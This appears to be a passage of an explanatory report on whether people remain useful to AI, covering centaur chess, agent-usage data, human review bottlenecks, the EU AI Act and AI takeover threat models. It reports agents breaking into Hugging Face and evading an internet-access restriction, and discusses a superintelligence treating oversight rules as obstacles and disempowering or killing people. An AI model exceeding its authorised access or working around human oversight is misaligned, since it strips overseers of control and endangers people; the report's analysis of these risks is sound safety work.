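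Showing that a centaur is worse than a program would require comparing the same program with and without a person, on equally fast computers and with the same time to think. Neither the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nor Medical Economics describes such a match. A player who always accepts the program's move will do as well as the program unless the clock runs out. Apart from losing on time, players will do worse only if they overrule the program and are wrong more often than right. Most people probably would be, and in a fast game even a player who is right could lose on time. But for a disciplined expert with days to think, it is safer to conclude that they add little or nothing than that they do harm.

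In chess, unlike in the seven clinical studies described earlier, people improved the play of a machine that was better than they were. If Coey's dates are right, centaurs kept their lead until about 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. So people can still be useful to an AI for a while after it overtakes them at a task. But the centaurs' lead didn't last, and a superintelligence would be much further ahead of people in most kinds of work than chess programs were in 2005.

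### Applying this to a superintelligence

The strongest reason to expect a similar outcome in other fields is that people help when they know something the AI doesn't. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people and AI did better together than separately, and found that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. By Arbital's standard, a superintelligence's estimates would be at least as good as any person's, so little of that advantage would remain.

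Practice could make people more useful than they have been in most experiments. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial received no training in using GPT-4, and a third of those given access had used it at most once before. Centaur players could spend years learning when their programs were unreliable. But this kind of learning helps only if the AI still has weaknesses that people can detect.

The experiments may also underestimate what people add because the tasks are so short. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases, whereas designing and building a power plant takes years. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but people scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32. An experiment that stopped after two hours would have missed the people's advantage. However, that comparison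 used AI from before mid-2025, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been growing quickly, so people may not keep their lead on long tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues also note that preventing a few very serious mistakes could justify including a person who lowers the average score, as in the earlier weld example. Most experiments are too small to measure this. If an AI misses one fatal flaw in every 10,000 designs, a trial with 250 designs has about a 2.5 percent chance of including a missed flaw, so it is unlikely to show whether an engineer would have caught it.

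Finally, researchers can grade only answers that they have some way to check. In the bird test they knew the species, and in the medical trials experienced doctors judged the answers. If a superintelligence designed a machine that no person understood, nobody could grade the design in the same way. An engineer might not help with such a design, or she might notice a problem that every known test had missed. Experiments on questions people can already answer give little indication of which is more likely.

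The scoring also has to include what people care about. If an experiment graded power plant designs only by cost and output, an engineer who chose a more expensive site to save the town's beach would count as having made the result worse.

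## How much people slow AI work today, and whether they are taken out

Experiments can test whether a person improves an AI's work, but not whether an organisation would keep that person if they slowed the work down. Workplaces offer some evidence on this, because managers and programmers now decide every day how much of an AI's work should wait for a person.

### How long the agents wait

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied what happened inside the company as AI agents took on more of the work. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran directly were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

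Yet these agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The figure covers interactive sessions, in which an employee gives an instruction, the agent works on it, and the employee replies.

The six-to-one ratio depends on how the company counted hours. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that the agents' total includes the time they spent generating text and using tools, but leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. It also includes the hours of subagents, which an agent starts to share out its work. If an agent starts five subagents that run side by side for an hour, they add five hours to the total. For people, Wilmers and colleagues multiplied the number of employees by 40 hours a week, so anyone who worked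 60 hours counted as 40. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* points out that an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, and that the ratio doesn't mean agents produced six times as much value.

Agents' hours first passed people's hours in March 2026, but Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* quotes the study as counting both interactive agents and autonomous ones, which run without an employee directing them, in that comparison. The August ratio covers only interactive agents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

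By Amdahl's law, eliminating the 80 percent could let a session finish five times sooner, if people answered instantly and just as well. But an agent can wait that long without anyone being idle. Suppose a programmer runs five agents. She takes four minutes to read one agent's result and write its next instruction, and the agent then works for four minutes. She needs 20 minutes to get round all five, so each agent works for four minutes in every 20 and waits for the other 16, or 80 percent of the time, although she never stops working.

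Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Waiting does not always do harm. A family car sits unused for most of the day, and the family loses little by it. An agent's wait does harm when somebody needs the finished work or when a rival will finish first.

Reading is a tighter limit than answering. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in interactive sessions, at 250 words a minute. For engineering and research staff, Financial Express reports an estimate of 424 hours a week. Someone who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of the text. Much of it is probably not worth reading, but an employee who approves the work still has to decide which parts to read.

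Employees have responded by writing instructions for their agents and building tools to watch them. This "meta-work" grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

Despite the waiting, the number of code changes per engineer grew about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters' output of code rose sharply. However, engineers with bigger projects may have had more reason to adopt agents, and writing more code isn't always an improvement. Code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reversed later than code the same person wrote by hand. But employees directed the agents and could reject bad code before it counted, so this result doesn't show how good the agents' code would have been without them.

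Anthropic is also an odd company to generalise from. It sells the agents it is measuring, it hasn't released the underlying data, and it tripled in size within a year. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports a warning from Wilmers and colleagues that much of what the company does can't be copied across the economy. Anthropic's figures are better evidence of what can happen when a firm uses agents for nearly everything than of what is happening in most firms.

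### Queues for review

Work also piles up waiting for a second person to review it. Chen and Stratton, who studied code review, put the wait at about 7 days before AI tools arrived and about 10.5 days after. The wait may have grown because reviewers had more changes to read, or because the changes were longer or harder to follow.

A wait that is half as long again doesn't require half as many changes again. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where work arrives at random,

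average time to get through = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose reviewers can handle ten changes a week and nine arrive. The average change gets through review in one week. If arrivals rise by less than 4 percent, to nine and a third a week, the average change takes a week and a half, because the reviewers had so little time to spare.

If arrivals rise above ten, the queue grows without limit. The team can hire reviewers, limit changes or use AI review. Ronacher considered the last two. The team can also review each change less carefully, which saves time and money but reduces what the human reviewer contributes.

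### What people still decide

People contribute a good deal even where agents do most of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and judged whether the person or Claude had made each one. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

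Agents did more between instructions when people made fewer of the decisions. They took about eight actions per instruction when the person made nearly all the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made nearly all the planning decisions.

There are at least two kinds of planning decisions, and a better AI would affect them differently. A shopkeeper who wants a program to track her stock has to say whether it should include goods on loan to customers. She may be the only one who knows, so an AI that served her would still have to find out, however good it was at programming. Choosing between two ways to store the data takes technical judgement, and the AI could easily become better at that than she is. The 70 percent figure combines both kinds, so we can't infer from it how much of the planning people would keep.

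The study also suggests that people's knowledge improved the results. The share of sessions with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, was 15 percent when the person seemed to be a novice at the task and 28 to 33 percent when they seemed to have at least intermediate skill. Experts rescued 15 percent of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4 percent for novices. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and similar value, which makes it less likely that experts chose easier tasks. But AI models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and someone who gives clear instructions and clearly confirms that the work is done may score higher on both.

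The study also didn't test what Claude would have achieved without human involvement. It covered only interactive sessions, so its count of decisions can't show how many people have already stopped taking part. Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of the total.

AI research is a better test for this debate, because an AI that could do it alone could improve itself without waiting for anyone. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. An intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to saving a task that would have failed. Since the figure leaves out tasks that failed,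 it doesn't show how often agents would fail if nobody stepped in.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took research questions from two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. A run on one of the papers with another company's model ended similarly. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. Still, the results fit the pattern in the coding sessions, where the agents needed little help carrying out the work and more help deciding what was worth doing.

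Anthropic's hiring also suggests this. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark says the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before." Junior employees fell from 27 to 9 percent of its new technical hires. Anthropic presumably thinks it still benefits from the judgement of at least some people.

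### The pressure to wait less

Competition can lead a firm to remove even a useful person from its work if rivals do without theirs. Suppose two firms build software for the same customers, and an agent needs two hours of work per project at either firm. At the first firm, the agent also waits eight hours for a person, so each project takes ten hours. The second firm halves the wait, so each project takes six. In 60 hours, the first firm finishes six projects and the second finishes ten.

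The second firm makes more mistakes because it skips checks. Say each project earns $10,000, and skipping the checks lets through one extra serious fault in every 20 projects. If a fault costs $50,000, the second firm earns $100,000 from ten projects, less an average of $25,000 for faults. That leaves $75,000, compared with the first firm's $60,000. The second firm can cut its prices, and the first will have to follow or lose customers. If a fault costs $100,000, the second firm makes only $50,000, which is less than the first. But if half of that cost falls on somebody else, such as a customer whose data leaks, the second firm is back to $75,000. Competition therefore leads firms to drop checks that are worth having when they don't bear the full cost of the faults.

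People who work with agents already feel pressure to go faster. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's report, one Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, has advised researchers to take themselves out of the loop so that they stop being the bottleneck. That advice suits experiments that a program can score, such as tests of whether a change makes a model train faster. It suits Kirgis and colleagues' questions much less well, because it took people to see that the answers weren't good enough.

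*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from firms to whole societies. Like Binder, it argues that governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's help, and it applies the same reasoning to companies and cultures. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people, organisations that use more of it outcompete those that use less, and people lose the influence that being needed gave them. These losses reinforce each other. For example, a company that makes its money from AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and a government that taxes such companies depends less on its voters.

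No AI has to want power or deceive anyone for this to happen. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it. They may see where the steps lead and still be unable to stop, because anyone who stops alone falls behind. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human control.

Societies have stopped races of this kind before. A factory that employed children could undercut one that didn't, until national laws banned child labor. People who still vote, own companies and sit in parliaments could pass similar laws about AI, and an AI that served them could warn them in time. But workers won many of those earlier laws while strikes could still hurt their employers, and people would have a much better chance of passing AI laws before they lose their economic importance.

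### When approval becomes routine

A person can also stay in the loop but stop doing anything useful there. Suppose the engineer must approve every change an AI makes to the power plant's control program. One change in 1,000 is dangerous, and a careful check takes her 15 minutes. Even if she never misses a dangerous change, she spends an average of 250 hours checking for each one she finds. If the AI improves until only one change in 10,000 is dangerous, that rises to 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

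At $100 an hour those checks cost $250,000, which is well worth paying if the change would have caused a $500 million accident. But someone who has checked for a year and found nothing is likely to check less carefully. Inc. Russia reports that a professor of information systems at Drexel University calls this a hidden risk of AI at work. An AI may be reliable for months, so employees learn that checking rarely changes anything, yet everyone still expects them to step in and take responsibility when it fails. This is an expert's opinion rather than a new finding, but it draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

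Some of the change may be less worrying than it looks. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This takes less time, and it works as long as the person can recognise problems.

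People may lose that ability. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and some worried that they were losing their deeper technical skills and becoming less able to supervise Claude. The survey recorded worries, not measured losses, but endoscopists' detection rates fell after they began using AI, which suggests that such losses can happen. The drop in junior hiring could have the same effect more slowly. Clark's company wants people with long experience, and most of them got it by doing the work that agents now do. A firm can hire experienced people from elsewhere for years, but if every firm does so, fewer and fewer people will have that experience.

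### Laws that require a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains one of the clearest legal duties to keep people involved. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people for credit, or form part of the safety controls of an electricity supply. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system.

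For most of these systems, Article 14 of the Act doesn't require the work to wait for anyone. An overseer who can stop the machine satisfies it, even if she rarely does, and in the terms used here she is a supervisor. The main exception is identifying people from their bodies at a distance, as with face recognition on a street camera. There, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so they are in the loop as approvers.

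Article 14 also leaves out much of the work where people slow AI most. A programming agent isn't high-risk merely because it writes code, and the Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research. Article 14 could cover the power plant's control system but not the AI that designed the plant.

These human oversight duties haven't begun to apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force that July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

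Liability instead makes somebody pay for mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. In the example of the two software firms, a rule like this would make the firm that caused a fault pay the whole $100,000 cost, and the careful firm would win again.

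But liability gives firms a reason to use whatever reduces mistakes, whether or not that is a person. If a second AI catches more faults than the engineer does, a firm that wants to avoid lawsuits will replace her with it. Liability would protect her job more reliably if courts treated leaving a person out as careless in itself, though a firm might then keep her mainly to have someone to blame.

### Developers who gave up speed

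In 2026 the leading developers slowed down several times for safety. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

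OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused the training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

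These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always keep companies from slowing down. Both companies gave up time despite having strong rivals and a lot of money at stake. People could also still stop the AI. OpenAI ended the training run after the agent got around its restriction, and the reports contain no evidence that the agent could have prevented this.

The pauses are limited evidence, though. They came after something went wrong, most lasted only weeks, and they don't seem to have put people back into the individual tasks that agents were doing. In February, months before its own pause, Anthropic had dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A firm can pause alone for two weeks much more easily than for two years, and when Anthropic's chief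 executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked the industry and governments to coordinate.

### Would such rules bind a superintelligence?

All of these restraints act on people, and none depends on what the AI thinks of the rule. A fine works because a company wants to keep its money, and a court order works because police can enforce it. OpenAI's pauses worked because its staff controlled the computers.

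How a superintelligence would treat Article 14 depends on its goals and its power. If it served people who wanted to obey the law, it would follow the rule for the same reason they did, and might keep to the rule's purpose better than a company in a hurry. If it had its own goals but people could still switch it off, it would treat the rule as an obstacle. It might wait for the engineer's approval as long as refusing to wait would delay it more, and look for ways to need her approval less often. If people could no longer switch it off or take anything from it, the rule would have no force. The law requires a way to stop the system, but only the system's design can keep it from interfering with that mechanism.

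Rules for people would therefore have most of their effect before such an AI existed. They could slow the removal of approvers, or lead developers to build in a veto that still worked when nobody could enforce it from outside. They could also keep more people practiced at refusing what a machine proposes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the period that matters, because they don't expect anyone to get a second chance after building a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Rules that delayed superintelligence by five years would not restrain the finished machine, but they would give developers five more years to work out how to build in goals that included waiting for people.

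## Whether being less efficient would mean being removed altogether

Suppose an AI no longer needs the engineer's advice or her hands, and no law can make it wait for her. She is then out of the loop, like anyone who has retired. She loses more than her job only if the AI would have to give something up to keep her alive and free, and doesn't care enough about her to do so.

### What happened to horses

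Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with horses shows what can happen to workers nobody needs. The number of horses fell by more than 80 percent after people had cars. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that better technology would have made the fall even steeper. If people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride, they would also replace many of the horses they now keep for pleasure.

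The 80 percent figure is right for the lowest point. Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime* (2025) puts the American peak at about 20 million horses, between 1910 and 1920. The country had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of about 87 percent. Numbers have partly recovered since then. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* cites a 2023 survey estimate of 6.7 million horses, about two-thirds below the peak. Few of those horses pull ploughs or carts, so the recovery supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that horses now depend mostly on people liking them.

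Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a massive upsurge in death, but the population figures alone don't establish one. If 20 million horses each live for 20 years, a million die of old age every year and a million foals replace them. If breeders cut the number of foals to 400,000 a year, the population falls by six million in a decade, about as fast as the number of American horses and mules ever fell. Owners did send many horses to slaughter, but a population can shrink this quickly without anyone killing an animal early. A human population could shrink in the same way if people had fewer children.

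Unlike horses, people own property, make laws and build the machines that may replace them, which weakens the comparison. The economist Wassily Leontief expected machines to displace human workers as they had displaced horses, but Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied in 2015 that people can choose not to become economically irrelevant. DeLong (2015), in *Must-Read*, quotes their reasons: people can own capital and vote for policies that protect them. They also warn that a few people own most of the capital. A World Economic Forum article (2015) raises the question of what would happen to people without property if their work, like that of horses, were no longer worth the cost of supporting them.

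Property and votes protect people only while somebody enforces them. Native Americans had their own land and laws, and European settlers still took most of the land. When cars replaced horses, the horses' fate depended on their owners, because cars have no goals. A superintelligence would take over people's work and also decide what happened to them. Having built it might protect people for longer than property or votes would, because they would have had a chance to influence what it wanted. If they managed to make it care about them, it could go on caring after it had stopped needing them.

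### Living beside a stronger species

Other animals suggest a more hopeful comparison. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young, though the wolves could easily eat them. The wolves seem to catch rodents more easily near the monkeys and may keep other predators away. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Even where neither side gains anything, the stronger species often leaves the weaker one alone. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, for example, and most people rarely think about plankton.

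People who argue from such cases expect a superintelligence to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. They accept that greater ability would make it easier to destroy people, but point out that it would also make it easier to work with them or find resources elsewhere. They therefore see no reason to think that a more capable AI would be more likely to choose to destroy people.

The bees are a poor guide to a superintelligence, because farmers have no cheaper way to pollinate most of their crops. If farmers had tiny robots that did it better, people would need some other reason to protect the bees. Jellyfish and plankton are safer because their survival doesn't depend on people finding them useful, but being ignored protects a species only if the stronger one doesn't want what it lives on. Loggers don't mean to harm the beetles in a rainforest, but the beetles die when the trees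 come down. As people became more capable, they cleared more forest and fished deeper water, and fewer species were beyond their reach. A superintelligence could reach much further, so whether we would be safe if it ignored us depends on how much it would gain from the things we need.

### The price of a little sunlight

People need sunlight, and Earth receives very little of what the Sun gives off. At Earth's distance d from the Sun, the light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share is therefore

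πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about one part in 2.2 billion. The owner of a power plant that earns $1 million a day would lose about 17 cents a year by giving up the same share.

Keeping human bodies running would take even less. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares put it at 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Feeding people would take many times more, because crops waste most of the light that falls on them.

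Sparing Earth could delay the AI as well as deprive it of light. If it didn't boil the oceans to cool its computers or turn Earth's matter into space probes, it would spread through space more slowly, and the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of its reach in the meantime. If the resources it could ever reach shrank by one part in ten billion each year, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 120 billion.

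The AI might also want the Sun's matter. *On eating the sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which could be used to make computers. The AI would give up much more by leaving the whole Sun burning than by leaving Earth its share of the light. It could take the Sun apart and light Earth with lamps, which might again use few of its resources, but it would have to do so deliberately.

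Even if a superintelligence only surrounded the Sun with solar panels (a Dyson sphere), sparing people would require it to leave a gap that followed Earth around its orbit and keep the panels' waste heat from making the planet too hot. This would take few resources compared with what a superintelligence could use, but it would have to do it deliberately.

### A small cost to an AI that doesn't care

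Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), responds to the claim that the size of the solar system makes us safe. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion. Earth's share of the sunlight corresponds to about $77 of that money, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky says the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Most people likewise don't feed the nearest anthill, though they could easily afford enough sugar to do it.

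This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the size of the solar system. If an AI places no value on people, it gains more from any use of the sunlight than from leaving it to them, however much other light it has.

Arnault is a less useful comparison for judging whether an AI would be so indifferent. He has to refuse most requests because giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost $616 billion, more than three times what he has. A superintelligence would only have to set aside resources once to spare everyone. Yudkowsky answers that it could use the same resources for any of far more than a few billion other things, so it would need some reason to choose sparing humanity. Humanity might stand out because it would have built the AI and written much of what the AI learned from.

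The AI's wealth also matters more than Yudkowsky's cookie example suggests. Arnault is so rich that a very weak reason to help you could be enough, though his fortune doesn't give him that reason. An AI that gained one part in 2.2 billion by taking our sunlight would leave it alone if it valued our survival even slightly more than that gain.

### How much concern would be enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes this argument in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them because it could use the energy in living things as well as the Sun's. He adds that killing them might be easier than watching them all in case they built a rival superintelligence.

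Christiano guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people, so even very weak preferences for or against their survival would matter more than the resources. He says a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend much more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also sees many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. Another commenter replies to the concern about a rival superintelligence that even several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

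Soares accepts that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans. So neither side's argument depends on people remaining useful. The two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to value people for their own sake, and about whether valuing them slightly would be enough to leave them alive and free.

The first disagreement is partly about what AIs learn from human writing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* imagines people discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want it to die out if saving it took few resources and carried no risk, and an AI that learned from human writing might pick up a similar attitude towards us. Christiano argues elsewhere that humans are the only intelligent minds we have seen, and they care a little about weaker creatures. AIs learn by imitating humans, and developers also reward them for seeming kind.

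Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to value things just because it had read about them. They suspect that picking up values this way is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. Soares also doubts that being able to write like a caring person means an AI cares about people, since an actor can play a saint convincingly without becoming one.

Humans are a single example, and they evolved among relatives and neighbours whose help they needed, so they tell us little about how often an AI would be kind. But the example makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI wouldn't care about people even a billionth as much as it cares about everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is stronger if that small amount of care could still lead to a terrible outcome for people.

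### Caring about the wrong thing

A billionth of the Sun's output would provide about 48 megawatts for each person alive, enough to power a town. An AI that devoted that much to what people actually wanted could give them very comfortable lives. But an AI could devote half of all resources to something that only resembled people, and the people now alive might get nothing.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish giving an AI some humanlike values from giving it all of our values at a low weight. They compare an AI that wants to preserve humanity with people who want to preserve nature. Many conservationists would remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the larvae that eat animals alive if they could. An AI might likewise want to keep humans but change them first.

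Even an AI that wanted free people to get what they wished for could harm them. It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or quietly steer their development towards its own tastes. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares think very few of the ways to care slightly about people would lead to a wonderful future, though they don't predict any of these outcomes.

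Christiano replies that we could avoid being killed without getting a wonderful future. If people were trying to help a weaker species and the creatures clearly hated it, most people would try something else. Similarly, an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human wishes to notice that we object to dying. This seems right for an AI that cares about what people want, but it doesn't help with one that cares about human bodies or about text that sounds like ours, because our objections wouldn't matter to it.

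Their exchange narrowed the disagreement. Soares said it had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep the people now alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. People warped in this way would still not be free.

### Putting numbers on it

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate how many people would die if AIs that their developers couldn't control took over. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that such AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care about people, or expect others, such as aliens they met later, to reward them for it. He puts the chance that this motive would exist and be enough at around 70 percent.

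An AI that cared only slightly about people might not protect them if it had rivals. Suppose two equally large AIs double their factories every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It ends the month half the size of its rival, so its share of the total falls from a half to a third. An AI without rivals might lose only one part in 120 billion from the same pause. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt adds that an AI might be too impatient to wait, or might never get round to protecting people because it mattered so little to it.

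Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. Roughly 15 percentage points of that come from the AIs' industrial growth, 5 from the takeover itself and 4 from AIs that actively want people dead. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected death toll is around half of everyone alive. He counts changing someone into a very different person without their consent as killing them, so his estimate includes some of the fates that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

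In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin recalls that the notes prompted a lot of discussion. One reader put the chance that the AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the chance that they would learn to care in training at only about 1 percent. The reader argues that if developers knew how to make an AI care about people in a lasting way, they would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Another reader expects either few deaths or almost complete extinction, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and an AI that had meant to spare them might then decide to kill them all.

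The difference between 85 percent and 15 percent comes from judgements about minds nobody has built, so the precise figures deserve little weight and are more useful for showing where people disagree. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone.

Some of these deaths would come from the struggle for power, before any AI was sure of winning. In Wiblin's interview, MacAskill proposes making AIs very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and letting people make credible contracts with them. An AI that preferred a small guaranteed reward to a gamble on gaining everything would have less reason to start a fight it might lose. But like the legal rights Salib and Goldstein propose, these measures would mainly protect people from weaker AIs.

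### Comfortable but powerless

People could also survive in comfort but have no say over the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) considers this a likely outcome if AIs value human welfare at least slightly. It also argues that being useless would protect people from exploitation. Farmers mistreat chickens because cheap eggs depend on it, but a superintelligence would have nothing to gain from treating us badly. If it kept us at all, it would do so for our sake, and it could easily look after us well.

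The reachable universe contains about four billion galaxies, so giving humanity one galaxy would use a smaller share of the AI's potential resources than the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. People might live like the residents of a village inside a huge nature reserve. They could choose their own mayor and power plant, but they couldn't move the boundary or stop the owners from building beyond it. Many might hardly notice these limits from day to day. The limits would matter more over a very long time, because a fixed supply of matter and energy would restrict how long people could live and how far they could develop.

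Humanity could also have a future without the people now alive. An AI that cared about humanity in general but was in a hurry to use Earth could record everyone's brain and bring them back later, or start again from human DNA and the contents of the internet. The second option would kill everyone now living. To rule it out, an AI would have to care about particular people and how they wanted to live.

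One commenter calls this kind of survival a fragile balance, because people would die out if the AI valued them a little less and would share real power with it if it valued them a little more. The balance may be less delicate, since keeping people alive would take so few resources that AIs with a wide range of values would do it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs able to keep their own values from drifting would protect humanity indefinitely. People would have to rely on the AI continuing to care about them, because if it stopped, they would have no work to withhold and no way to enforce an agreement.
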